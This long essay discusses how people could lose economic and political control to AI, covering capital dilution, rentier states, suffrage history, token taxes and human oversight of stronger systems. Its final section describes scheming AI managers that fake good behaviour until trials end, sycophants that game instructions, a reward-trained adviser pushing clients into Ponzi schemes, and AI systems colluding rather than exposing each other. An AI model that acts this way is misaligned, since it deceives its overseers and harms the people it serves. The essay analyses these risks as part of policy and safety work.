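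Even someone who owns something everybody needs can't collect all the value it produces. Suppose a landlord knows that a farmer can make £100 a year from a field, and charges £95. A manufacturer could make £1,000 a year on the same field but doesn't tell the landlord, who gladly accepts £200. The manufacturer keeps £800 and can soon buy land. To avoid this, the landlord would have to charge each tenant the most that tenant would pay, which economists call perfect price discrimination. That requires knowing what the tenant knows. Millidge argues that human investors would know far too little about a fast-changing AI economy, so some of the gains would go to AI systems.

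### How fast a small leak adds up

In Millidge's view, the original owners can keep control of a growing economy only if they capture practically all the new value. If newcomers get even 1% in each "economic generation", they reinvest it and the original owners' share shrinks geometrically. He gives no formula, but the claim is easy to work out. Let people own everything at first, and let a fraction *l* of what they own pass to AI systems in each round. After *n* rounds people own this share of the total:

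(1 − *l*)^*n*

With a leak of 1%, the share halves after about 69 rounds. With a leak of 10%, it halves after about 7.

How fast people's share of capital shrinks depends largely on whether the leak is a percentage of what they own or of what their capital earns. Suppose that capital earns 5% a year, that people and AI systems reinvest everything, and that 1% of people's earnings leak. People's capital then grows by 4.95% a year, and their share takes more than 1,400 years to halve. If capital earns 45% a year, the growth rate in Hanson's model once machines replace workers, their share halves in about 220 years. Fast growth speeds up dilution, as Millidge says, but a leak of 1% of earnings would matter little in anyone's lifetime.

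Millidge thinks the real leak is much larger. He guesses that established owners now get less than half of newly created value. If people lost half their earnings this way, their share would halve in about 29 years at 5% growth and in about four years at 45%.

Capital can also flow back. Suppose a tax takes a fraction *t* of the AI systems' holdings each round and gives it to people. If people's share is *h*, their share in the next round is

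(1 − *l*)*h* + *t*(1 − *h*)

The share stops changing when the leak, *lh*, equals the tax, *t*(1 − *h*). That happens at

*h* = *t* / (*t* + *l*)

| Leak per round | Tax per round | People's share settles at |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 0% |
| 1% | 1% | 50% |
| 1% | 9% | 90% |
| 10% | 1% | About 9% |
| 10% | 10% | 50% |
| 10% | 90% | 90% |

People therefore don't need to capture everything, provided someone can enforce a return flow that is large compared with the leak. If the leak is 10%, keeping nine-tenths of the capital would take a tax of 90% a round, which is close to confiscation, so preventing a large leak is much easier than making up for one. Whether a state would keep levying such a tax on behalf of people whose work it didn't need is a political question that can't be settled with the formula.

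The formula also assumes that AI systems own whatever people lose. The newcomers of the Industrial Revolution were human, and if future newcomers are AI systems, humans may still own them. Trammell and Patel note that founders and early employees now get a large part of the gains from fast-growing firms, so existing wealth holders don't get all of them. Trammell and Patel expect those gains to go to the owners of AI systems once the systems do the founders' work. The landlord in the earlier example would lose money to the manufacturer, but another investor would own the manufacturer.

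AI systems also have no legal right to own anything now, and that may not change. *Dos Capital*, a commentary on Trammell and Patel's essay, replies that AI systems without property would find it very difficult to do business, and that if they could own capital, they would end up with all of it. The first claim is doubtful, because a purchasing manager can sign contracts worth millions in her employer's name without owning any of the goods, and an AI system could do the same. The second is more persuasive, since a system that spends nothing on itself and invests as well as anyone will accumulate capital faster than owners who have to live on their returns.

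Finally, people could have AI agents invest for them, which would reduce the gap in knowledge behind most of the leaks. One reader of Millidge's essay imagined an Industrial Revolution in which aristocrats with a given share of the capital also had the complete loyalty of the same share of industrialists and workers. Those aristocrats would probably have kept their dominant position. This argument holds only if the agents are loyal and about as capable as the systems that invest for themselves.

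Consistent with his assumptions, Millidge wants to prevent the creation of AI systems that can copy themselves, trade and cover their own costs without human direction, but he does not object to agents that follow people's instructions. He thinks people could live much better than they do now while their share of the economy shrinks towards zero, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment.

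### What happened to the landowners

Britain's landowners fared much better under industrialisation than the comparison suggests. Around 1850, over half of the country's cultivated land still belonged to a few thousand families, and landowners dominated Parliament for most of the nineteenth century. Even historians who describe a long decline say it began late. According to *The Decline and Fall of the British Aristocracy*, a review of David Cannadine's history in the London Review of Books, these families were the richest and most powerful aristocracy in Europe in 1870, about a century after the first water-powered cotton mills.

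More recent research dates the loss of wealth later still. *A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018* (Bond and Morton, 2024) uses probate records, which give the value of a dead person's estate, for 3,074 of the 4,014 hereditary peers who died in that period. It finds that the peers' wealth began to fall only after the First World War and was not linked to the price of farmland. *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022), which used similar records, dates the serious decline from the Second World War. It explains that new peerages for very rich businessmen hid what was happening to the older families between the wars. The Conversation reports that peers' mean wealth fell from over £20 million in today's money, early in the twentieth century, to about £5 million.

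Owning factories instead of land did not protect the newer peers. They started out much richer than the landed families, but the difference disappeared over time. *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* therefore attributes the decline mainly to post-war politics and taxes, which affected both groups. Bond and Morton likewise find that the peers' share of the nation's wealth shrank along with that of other rich people. They think that inheritance tax reduced recorded estates largely by encouraging families to avoid it, so some of the missing wealth may have gone unrecorded. On this evidence, the state and the spread of wealth to other people hurt the peers more than competition from industrialists did.

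The records begin in 1858, after industrialists had already made many fortunes, so they can't show how far landowners had fallen behind by then. The figures also leave out property that families had tied up in legal settlements, including most of the great estates, so it is not very surprising that the wealth they do cover did not follow the price of farmland. Britain was also a mild case, since revolutionaries in France and Russia took aristocrats' land by force.

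The peers lost political control before they lost their money. In 1911, when their average wealth was close to its highest, Parliament took away the House of Lords' power to veto most laws. New parties and a wider electorate had made it harder for a hereditary chamber to overrule elected politicians. Millidge's comparison is therefore stronger as a warning about control than as an account of how owners lose their wealth. But the peers lost power to people who could vote, strike and form parties, and AI systems can't yet do any of these.

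### What shareholders can and can't do

Millidge's remaining reason would apply even if people kept all their shares. Managers deal with a company every day, whereas investors mostly know what managers tell them. Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means made this separation of ownership and control famous in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932). They examined the 200 largest American companies outside finance and judged that managers controlled 44% of them, because no shareholder owned enough to challenge the board. The largest shareholder of the telephone company AT&T owned less than 1% of its shares.

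Shareholders still have substantial powers. They elect directors, vote on mergers, and can sue directors who breach their duties. If enough of them sell their shares, the price falls and someone may buy the company to replace its managers. But they can't decide what the company makes, whom it hires or what it charges, because the law gives those decisions to the board. In the United States, most resolutions that shareholders propose are only advisory. Some shareholders also have shares with extra votes, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta, where he can win even if most of the other shareholders oppose him.

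Small shareholders have little reason to use their powers. Suppose a woman owns $10,000 of shares in a company worth $100 billion, and she could raise its value by 1% by studying its business and campaigning for a better director. The shareholders together would gain $1 billion, but she would gain only $100, so she would lose money if the campaign cost her more than that. Small investors can still win when big ones join them. In 2021 the investment firm Engine No. 1 got three directors elected to ExxonMobil's board while owning about 0.02% of the company, because some of the largest funds voted for its candidates.

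AI agents could make owners more active. For a few cents, an agent could read every company's accounts and vote, so the woman in the example would no longer have to weigh weeks of work against $100. Millions of agents could also agree on a candidate far more easily than millions of people could. But the companies' own AI systems would prepare those accounts. In Anthropic's trading experiment, people with weaker agents mostly didn't notice they were getting worse deals. Shareholders whose agents were weaker than the management's might not notice either.

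Owners control managers whose work they don't understand mainly by being able to fire them. A family that hires an outsider to run a luxury brand doesn't need to know how to run it, because it can compare the outsider's results with what other managers have achieved. This kind of control becomes harder if every candidate is an AI system, especially if the systems are copies of one another or learned from the same data, because each new manager could be much the same as the last.

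Companies also respond to some of their owners' wishes much more than to others. Nearly all shareholders want higher returns, and managers who neglect returns risk their jobs. A retired nurse whose pension fund owns part of a chemical company may also want clean water in her town, but the fund will probably never ask her about it. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's terms, the company tracks her reasons for wanting returns but not her reasons for wanting clean water. An AI economy could likewise pay its human owners very well while responding to little else they care about.

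### Which people would own it

Trammell and Patel mostly assume that people will own the capital, and ask which people. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. A worker with two hands gains little from a third hammer, so as the rich accumulated capital, its returns fell and wages rose. They expect this to stop once robots can use the hammers. Owners could then add capital without needing more workers, and their share of income would rise towards 100%.

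Most people own little of the capital that would benefit. According to Trammell and Patel, the richest tenth of American households own 93% of publicly traded shares, and the poorer half own 1%. The poorer half would have almost nothing to live on if wages disappeared and nobody shared the returns on capital with them.

Trammell and Patel expect the gap to keep growing, because people with large fortunes can pay for better advice and buy into private firms. They think almost everything will eventually belong to the people who start out richest, save the most and take the right amount of risk. They determine the right amount of risk with the Kelly rule, a formula for making wealth grow as fast as possible over many investments. If a bet has a 60% chance of doubling the stake and a 40% chance of losing it, the rule is to stake 20% of one's wealth each time. Someone who stakes everything each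 time has a 0.6% chance of having any money left after ten bets.

They also expect inequality between countries to persist. Poor countries have been catching up by importing equipment that makes their workers more productive, but this no longer helps when production doesn't need workers.

Their main remedy is a steeply progressive tax on capital. It would need international agreement, because investors can move their money to countries with lower taxes, and fast growth makes this easier. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries and reinvests all the returns in the one with the lower tax. If capital earns 5% a year, that country will hold twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after about eight years. If capital earns 100% a year, this takes less than a year.

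If Trammell and Patel are right, humanity as a whole stays in charge of the economy, but most people do not. Millidge's dilution formula can't show this difference because it combines all human owners into one group. The human share could be 90% whether everyone owns an equal part of it or a few hundred families own it all.

### Objections to the forecast

Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) argues that the owners' share of income could rise to 60% or 70% and stop there. For it to approach 100%, machines would have to replace people perfectly at everything, or capital would have to keep accumulating forever. Savers will accumulate capital only while it earns enough to make waiting worthwhile, perhaps 3–5% a year after depreciation. Shortages of land or energy could push returns below that, and so could rapid progress, which makes equipment obsolete sooner. Trammell and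 Patel themselves cite an estimate that graphics processors lose 30% of their value each year, so $1,000 of them would be worth about $170 after five years. Economic Forces adds that a tax on capital would hurt workers as long as their labor still matters, because they would have less equipment to work with.

AI capital also becomes obsolete quickly, so its owners would have to keep making good investment decisions or rely on someone else to make them. A landowner in 1800 could ignore an estate for ten years and still have the land, but a data centre neglected for that long would be worth very little.

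*Dos Capital* objects to Trammell and Patel's largely undefended assumption that people will keep both their capital and the ability to decide what to do with it. A comment under Trammell and Patel's essay makes a similar point, citing Millidge to argue that the human share of capital will fall to roughly zero. Trammell and Patel explain why new fortunes would go to the owners of AI systems, but not how people would direct investments that they understood much less well than the systems making them.

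In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* (2026), the technology analyst Ben Thompson asks whether it would matter who owned the robots if everyone could have whatever they wanted. He thinks people worry about inequality because they compare themselves with others. He also expects people to keep finding work for each other. Agriculture employed 81% of Americans in 1810 and 1% two centuries later, and many workers moved into jobs that nobody in 1810 could have imagined. Like Susskind, he thinks customers will prefer a person for some of this work, and he argues that if envy survives, this preference should too.

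Abundance would relieve worries about living standards, but it wouldn't give anyone control. A household that got everything free from the owner of the robots would depend on that owner's goodwill, much as Pettit's horse depends on its rider's. The jobs Thompson predicts wouldn't give people control either, if Restrepo is right that workers "would not be missed".

Thompson also finds it odd that AI could become so capable and still remain under human control and today's property law. He thinks a future in which people can't control it is more realistic, and he expects ideas about property to change considerably if AI does bring abundance. *Dos Capital* notes that Trammell and Patel's own tax would mildly infringe private property. Keeping people in control as owners, and having more than a few owners, requires property rights that voters can override but AI systems can't.

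## Whether states answer to citizens whose work they do not need

Voters can override property rights only if the government does what they want. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a government has a practical reason to listen to its citizens while it needs their taxes and military service. Charles I of England ruled without Parliament for eleven years, funding his government with customs duties, fines and a levy called ship money, until a war against the Scots cost more than these brought in. In 1640 he had to summon Parliament to ask for taxes, and its members demanded limits on his power.

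A *rentier state* gets much of its income from a source other than taxes on its citizens, usually oil. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, credits the term's current meaning to Hussein Mahdavy, who applied it to states that receive substantial rents from foreigners. Hazem Beblawi added that only a few people in such a state produce this income, while most only distribute or spend it. The government can choose not to tax its citizens, which leaves them with less bargaining power.

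### The intelligence curse

Kulveit and colleagues mention oil states in passing, but Drago and Laine's *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) bases its argument on them. Drago and Laine think that governments and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes and profits, and because they affect whether leaders stay in power, by voting or by threatening to revolt. If AI does the work, the first reason disappears. The government still collects taxes, but from companies that sell or use AI, so a new school adds nothing to its revenue.

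They name this the intelligence curse after the *resource curse*, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and stay poorer than others. They expect the intelligence curse to be stronger. Oil runs out, which gives its owners a reason to develop other industries, and an oil state still needs people to staff its ministries and army.

Taxes on work could shrink quickly. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, use a formula by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that a government can raise by taxing labour, as a share of national output:

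(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to capital, and ε reflects how strongly taxable work responds to the tax. If ε is 0.5, the limit is about 46% of output when workers receive 60% of income, and below 10% when they receive 10%.

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. They say the curse is taking hold when revenue starts to look like that of Norway, which gets about 30% from oil, Saudi Arabia, which gets 75%, or the Democratic Republic of Congo, which gets about a third from mining. These figures complicate their argument, because Norway is among the richest countries in the world and Congo among the poorest, though both depend on resources to about the same extent.

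### Why the rich gave poorer men the vote

The vote might protect people after they have lost their economic value, but how well it would do so depends partly on why they got it. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that the rich in nineteenth-century Europe let poorer men vote, despite expecting higher taxes as a result, because they feared revolution and could not prevent it by promising payments. The poor knew that the payments would stop once the threat had passed. With the vote, they could set taxes themselves even when there was no unrest.

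Some invented numbers show how the model works. Suppose a worker earns 100 a year, the highest workable tax would add 50, and a revolution would leave each worker with 130 a year for good. Workers value next year's income at 90% of this year's. They are able to revolt only in some years, each with probability *q*. If the rich pay the full 50 in those years and nothing in the others, workers who could revolt now will value the offer as much as a steady income of

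105 + 45*q*

If revolt is possible in one year out of twenty, the payments are worth about 107 to workers. A revolution would give them 130, so the rich have to offer them the vote, which is worth 150. If revolt is possible in four years out of five, the payments are worth up to 141, and the rich can prevent a revolution without sharing power. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may explain why Germany, which had the largest left-wing party in Europe, set up a welfare state without extending the vote, while Britain and France extended it. If a revolution would leave workers with less than the 100 they already have, the rich give them neither money nor votes.

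Acemoglu and Robinson's most detailed evidence comes from Britain. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the reform bill of 1831, told Parliament that his aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". He was trying to win over opponents of reform, so he had a motive to stress the danger. Riots broke out in Hyde Park in 1866, and a year later a second reform raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that other causes contributed: the elite's values changed, its factions competed for new supporters, and the middle class pushed for reform. They think these causes mattered especially for women's suffrage.

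The model also assumes that nobody can take the vote away. In France, new restrictions in 1850 took the vote from 2.8 million men, soon after the country had introduced universal male suffrage. Acemoglu and Robinson defend the assumption by arguing that people are harder to exclude once they have the vote and have formed parties. But part of that difficulty comes from what the excluded people might do in response. So the theory doesn't establish that people who got the vote by being dangerous would keep it once they stopped being dangerous.

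### What oil does to democracy

Ross tested the effect of oil on democracy with data on 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He measured fuel exports as a share of national output and rated each government from 0 to 10, where 10 is the most democratic. He allowed for income, the Muslim share of the population, membership of the OECD, and how democratic the country had been five years before. Dependence on oil at the level of Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait lowered a state's rating by about 1.5 points. Other minerals had a similar effect, but farm exports, which employ more people and bring the state less money, did not.

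The damage was greater in poor countries. For a country of 20 million people with an average income of $800, the model predicts that a new oil field exporting $10 billion a year would lower the score by 0.93 points. At an average income of $8,000, the drop would be 0.16 points.

Ross also examined how oil might make states less democratic. States that relied more on personal and corporate taxes were more democratic, as the theory of the rentier state predicts. But controlling for taxes reduced the estimated effect of oil by only 17%, and the effect of taxes faded within two or three years. Oil exporters also spent more on their armed forces, but those forces were not larger.

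Ross reports in a footnote that oil no longer had a statistically significant effect when he compared each country only with itself at other times. This is a serious weakness because oil exporters differ from other countries in their history and institutions, and some of those differences might explain both their oil dependence and their lack of democracy.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo made this objection the basis of a 2011 study. An earlier draft, *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo 2007), describes records that begin before each country became a major producer, as early as 1821 for Mexico and Venezuela. They compared countries with their own past, with neighbours that had little oil, and with a similar country. Venezuela, for example, was poor and authoritarian when it discovered oil in 1917, and so was neighbouring Colombia, which found none until 1977.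 They concluded that oil and minerals had no general effect on democracy. In the published version, many of their tests suggested a benefit.

These country-by-country tests left out Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, which were major oil producers before they became independent and so had no earlier period for comparison. Rentier state theory was largely about such countries. But Haber and Menaldo got a consistent result from a wider set of countries between 1961 and 2000.

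Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reexamined the same data and found that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the period before the 1970s, but that since about 1980 oil had clearly made authoritarian countries less likely to become democratic. Andersen and Ross attribute the change to governments in developing countries, which in the 1970s captured oil profits that had, in large part, gone to foreign companies.

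*Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) followed 36 countries after their oil production had peaked. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. After 15 years, their democracy scores had risen by an average of nine percentage points relative to the general trend, and by about 20 points among the larger producers. Following countries over time avoids much of the problem in Ross's first study, though falling production may have changed these countries in other ways too.

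On balance, the evidence supports a resource curse in recent decades, but not a universal law. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, suggest it may exist only in certain periods or regions. They note that the United States and Canada industrialised partly with resource revenue and remained democracies, and that oil revenue arguably sustained democracy in Venezuela for decades.

If Andersen and Ross are right, the comparison with AI depends on who gets the profits. A government that taxed AI companies heavily would resemble an oil state after 1980. If the companies kept most of the money, the government would be poor, and the companies would be the organisations that could do without people. The studies of oil states are much less informative about that case.

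### Living well without a say

Irwin and colleagues write that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in "abject poverty". The claim about Oman is hard to reconcile with figures that Drago and Laine quote from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries received slightly more than $8,000 a person in resource income between 1995 and 2014, and the same autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, when the average for the Middle East was 32. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell from 263 to 109.

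The World Bank also classifies Saudi Arabia as a high-income country. Venezuela has had mass poverty since its economy collapsed in the 2010s, but by then it had been exporting oil for most of a century, so dependence on oil can't fully explain the poverty.

Drago and Laine also use Congo loosely. They cite its $24 trillion of untapped minerals alongside the 73.5% of its people who lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. But untapped minerals earn a government nothing, and the World Bank passage they quote attributes the poverty to conflict, instability and authoritarian rule. Congo is therefore weak evidence about what governments do when they have plenty of money and don't need taxpayers.

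Eibl and Hertog think rulers in oil states spend money on the public when they fear being overthrown. Sultan Qaboos, for instance, took power in Oman in 1970 during a rebellion. He gave Omanis clinics and schools but no power to replace him. Drago and Laine object that such benefits may not last, because a ruler who has bought off his people can always go back to repressing them. Still, Oman shows that a state can treat people well for decades without needing their taxes or giving them control.

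Norway's oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 a person, and Norwegians elect the politicians who decide how to use it. The economist Steinar Holden, a former adviser to Norway's finance ministry, doubts that other countries can easily copy this arrangement, because Norway already had a stable democracy, capable officials and working courts when it discovered oil. Drago and Laine also cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that fairly democratic countries did not.

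This is encouraging for democracies that expect large revenues from AI. But Norway gets about 70% of its revenue from other sources, and Norwegians run its ministries and serve in its army. Its case shows how a democracy fares when it needs its citizens somewhat less, but there is no example yet of one that doesn't need them at all.

### The king who signs the laws

Citizens might also keep the vote while it gradually stops affecting what the government does. In his exchange with Davidson, Kulveit gave the example of the British monarchy. The country's tax office is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king no longer has any real say in what taxes it collects or how the government spends the money.

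One reader replied that kings had not lost their power quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed in 1649. James II fled in 1688, and his successors had to accept limits on their power. After the American and French revolutions, monarchs had good reason to give up power peacefully. On this view, the right comparison for AI is a violent takeover in some countries, followed by peaceful surrender in others.

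Each side has part of the history right. By 1689, force had established that monarchs could not raise taxes or keep an army in peacetime without Parliament's consent. The monarchy lost much of its remaining power without bloodshed. When William IV dismissed his government in 1834, the ministers who replaced it could not get a majority in Parliament and resigned within months. No British monarch has dismissed a government since. Nobody had to threaten William, because he could not govern without the money and laws that only Parliament could provide.

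The monarchy therefore suggests that formal authority means little once its holder depends on someone else for money, though it is poor evidence that people lose power without anyone noticing. Citizens who lived on payments from an automated state would also depend on someone else for money, even if their elected representatives still had to approve every law.

### Rich minorities

Economic dominance does not automatically bring political power either. In *World on Fire* (2003), the legal scholar Amy Chua describes "market-dominant minorities", ethnic groups that control much of a country's business while others control its politics. By her estimate, Chinese Indonesians made up about 3% of the population in 1998 and controlled around 70% of the private economy. A few tycoons did well under President Suharto's protection, but when his rule collapsed that year, rioters attacked Chinese homes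 and shops. Uganda's Asian minority ran much of the country's trade until Idi Amin expelled it in 1972.

White South Africans under apartheid, in contrast, were a rich minority that controlled the state. They denied the majority the vote and commanded the police and the army. The rich minorities in Indonesia and Uganda had no army of their own.

AI companies might likewise earn most of a country's income and still have to obey a government that the majority elected. But the same examples are a warning to people who hope to live on their shares after AI systems have taken over the police, the army and the administration, because those people would then be the rich minority without an army.

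### Soldiers who can't refuse

In all these cases, the people who enforced the government's orders were human. According to the sociologist Theda Skocpol, whom Ross cites, Iran spent much of its oil wealth before 1979 on the military. The shah still lost power after oil workers went on strike in late 1978, cutting off most of the country's exports, and the army declared itself neutral in February 1979. A ruler with automated oil fields and automated troops would not have faced either problem.

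In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) examines a future in which states do not need their citizens' work, which he considers unlikely but catastrophic. Military strength would no longer depend on a country's population, so the rich and powerful would have an incentive to undo reforms such as public education, and none to support a basic income. He compares ordinary people to the samurai, skilled swordsmen who were no match for conscripted peasants with rifles. Rifles made ordinary people more valuable to the state, however, whereas AI in Carvalho's scenario would make them less valuable.

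Whether a weapon concentrates power depends partly on how many people can afford it. Drago and Laine cite research on bronze, which was so scarce that a small class of warriors in chariots could dominate the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm mass infantry, and power and wealth became less concentrated. AI resembles both metals, since data centres cost billions but rebels can afford small drones. Drago and Laine still expect governments to gain the advantage, partly through AI surveillance, which Kulveit and colleagues also describe.

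In the invented example, that would lower the value of a revolt from 130 to less than what workers already had. Automating work has the opposite effect, because people without wages have less to lose by revolting. The order therefore matters. If jobs disappear while soldiers and police officers are still human, governments will have good reason to make concessions. If security forces are automated first, people may have lost that leverage by the time they need it.

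### Taxing AI before people lose their leverage

Irwin and colleagues want governments to start taxing AI while they still have a reason to care about their citizens. They propose a *token tax*, named after the small units, often pieces of words, by which AI companies bill for the use of their models. With a 10% tax, a company would owe ten cents on every dollar it billed for tokens. The money would go to the country where the customer used the AI, so countries without AI companies would also benefit.

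AI companies might report too few tokens, so Irwin and colleagues would have the cloud providers that run the models check the count from outside. If that failed, the providers would apply a rate based on average use and, as a last resort, audit the system from the inside.

The tax would cover only sales to final customers. A company that used AI to serve other businesses would not pay it, because Irwin and colleagues don't want to discourage investment. They design the tax for an economy in which people are still the main consumers. If automated companies came to trade mostly with one another, the tax would miss most of their sales when people needed the revenue most. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that countries with leading AI companies might also try to block the tax.

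A token tax would raise money without giving the government any new reason to spend it on citizens. A later government could repeal the tax or spend the proceeds on something else. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half, even though Alaskans still had the vote and their economic value, and the state's supreme court upheld his decision.

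The rich face this problem in Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, where nobody believes their promise of future payments because they will be free to break it. Putting the tax into a constitution would make it harder to repeal, but only while courts and officials enforced the constitution. If citizens were given shares in AI companies instead of yearly payments, a hostile government would have to confiscate property rather than just stop paying. The shares might still lose their value or give their owners little control.

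Drago and Laine would rather keep people useful, so that governments still need them. They want developers to build AI that helps ordinary people create economic value and compete with established companies, and to prevent any small group from monopolising the technology. This would preserve people's bargaining power, which a tax cannot do. But it requires people with AI tools to remain more useful than AI systems working alone, and in Restrepo's model people's contribution eventually becomes negligible.

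Adopting a tax early has one political advantage. People notice when a government cuts a payment they already receive, and in 2018 Alaskans elected a governor who had promised to restore the full dividend. People are more likely to win a fight over such a cut while the state still needs their work.

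## Whether people can supervise stronger systems and take decisions back

A court can order a ministry to correct its automated benefits system, but the order helps only if someone can tell whether the system now complies and can switch it off if it doesn't. Economists call the person who wants something done the principal and the one who does it the agent. Employers and shareholders have always had agents who know more than they do. With AI, that gap in knowledge could grow until the principal can't judge the work at all.

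Cotra's eight-year-old heir is already in that position. In her fullest version of the example, three kinds of adults apply to run the child's trillion-dollar company. "Saints" want to look after the child's long-term interests. "Sycophants" do whatever pleases the child now or satisfies the letter of the instructions. "Schemers" want the company's wealth for purposes of their own. The child can try three tests, and none of them works:

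- *Ask the applicants to explain their strategies.* An eight-year-old can't tell a good strategy from one that merely sounds good.
- *Hire the adult who makes the same decisions as the child would.* An adult who really ran a company like an eight-year-old would ruin it, and a schemer could imitate the child until the job was safe.
- *Let several adults run things for a while and keep the one with the best results.* A sycophant will produce results that please a child, and a schemer will behave well until the trial ends.

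The last test resembles how developers train AI systems, largely by rewarding behaviour that people rate highly. Cotra imagines a financial adviser system that learns to put its customers' money into Ponzi schemes because the returns look so good. A child who chooses badly may grow up penniless and "powerless to reverse that".

The example leaves out most of what protects real owners. Someone who inherits a shipping firm and knows nothing about ships can hire auditors, compare the firm with its rivals and sue a dishonest manager. Cotra reports that optimists expect AI systems to help in a similar way, by exposing one another's misconduct. Pessimists expect the systems to cooperate instead, once they are collectively stronger than people. Optimists also think developers will get practice with milder versions of the problem first, while pessimists often expect only a couple of years between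 the first real schemers and systems powerful enough to decide humanity's future.

### Four kinds of control

An owner can set a manager's goals, check the results, veto decisions or replace the manager. These call for very different amounts of expertise.

Setting goals takes little expertise. A patient knows better than any surgeon whether two more years of life are worth a painful recovery. Stating goals is harder, because a sycophant will follow the instructions literally. An heir who asks for as much money in the bank as possible may find that the sycophant raised it by selling every factory the company owns.

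Checking results can be easy or nearly impossible. Finding the two prime numbers that multiply to 8,633 takes some work, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 89 and 97 do. Nobody can confirm that a different investment plan would have left a company richer after thirty years.

A veto demands the most from the owner, who has to judge each decision in the time available before it takes effect. Replacing a manager takes much less knowledge of the work, but the owner still has to notice that the results are poor, find someone better and be able to make the manager leave. Cotra's child would probably not notice the poor results in time.

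People can therefore do without a veto on each decision if the other kinds of control work. A hospital's board, for example, sets the budget, compares death rates with those of other hospitals and can dismiss a surgeon, but it does not approve each operation.

### When people check a better system

Many experiments have tested something close to a veto by showing people an AI system's answer and letting them make the final decision. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. The results are given as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23).

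When people were better than the AI at a task, the combination outperformed both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). In one experiment, an AI told fake hotel reviews from real ones with 73% accuracy, people with 55%, and the two together with 69%. When the same researchers tested bird identification from photographs, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% and the two together scored 90%. Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that people who know a task well also know when to trust the AI.

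A little algebra shows why checking gets harder as the system improves. Suppose an AI system answers yes-or-no questions and is right with probability *a*. A person overturns a fraction *f* of its right answers and corrects a fraction *r* of its wrong ones. Together they are right with probability

*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*r*

This is higher than *a* only if

*r* / *f* > *a* / (1 − *a*)

For the hotel reviews, the right-hand side is 2.7, so the person has to be 2.7 times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one. For a system that is right 99% of the time, the person has to be 99 times as likely. Someone who catches half of that system's mistakes still does more harm than good if they overturn more than about one in 200 of its correct answers.

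The formula counts all mistakes equally, though some matter far more than others. A bank may be willing to block a few legitimate payments to stop one that would empty a customer's account. The experiments also measure accuracy, not control. In the hotel task, giving a human the final say led to four fewer correct answers in every hundred. A regulator might accept that loss to have a person who is accountable for the decision, but a company under pressure from competitors has a reason not to.

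The pattern has held up for newer AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them absent from the earlier review. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). If scores follow a bell curve, the second gap means the average team scored at about the 36th percentile of the stronger party's results.

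Fewer than one in ten of the comparisons included the AI working alone, so there is much less evidence for the second figure. AI agents also did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the three researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage. More encouragingly for human control, teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though the studies don't establish that the division of labour was the cause. Dividing the labour can also leave people with little control, as when a person only sets the goal and the system does the rest.

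### The human half of a chess team

Chess once seemed to show that a person could add something even to a superhuman machine. In 1998 Garry Kasparov introduced a form of the game in which each player consults an engine, and from 2005 open "freestyle" tournaments allowed any combination of people and computers. Two American amateurs won the first major tournament. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024) reports that teams of people and computers outperformed both the best humans and the best machines between 2005 and 2008. Players said they had learned where their own judgment was better than the program's, although the program was stronger overall.

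Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship in correspondence chess, reproduces a game in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) in which the engines of the time favoured a sequence of moves that won a pawn. Edwards saw that it led to a drawn endgame, because the opponent could permanently block the extra pawn. He chose a different move whose benefits lay further ahead than the engines could calculate, and he won. After engines based on neural networks arrived, Edwards took the world title with only two more wins than losses, and one of the wins came from an opponent's clerical error. Strong tournaments now regularly end with every game drawn.

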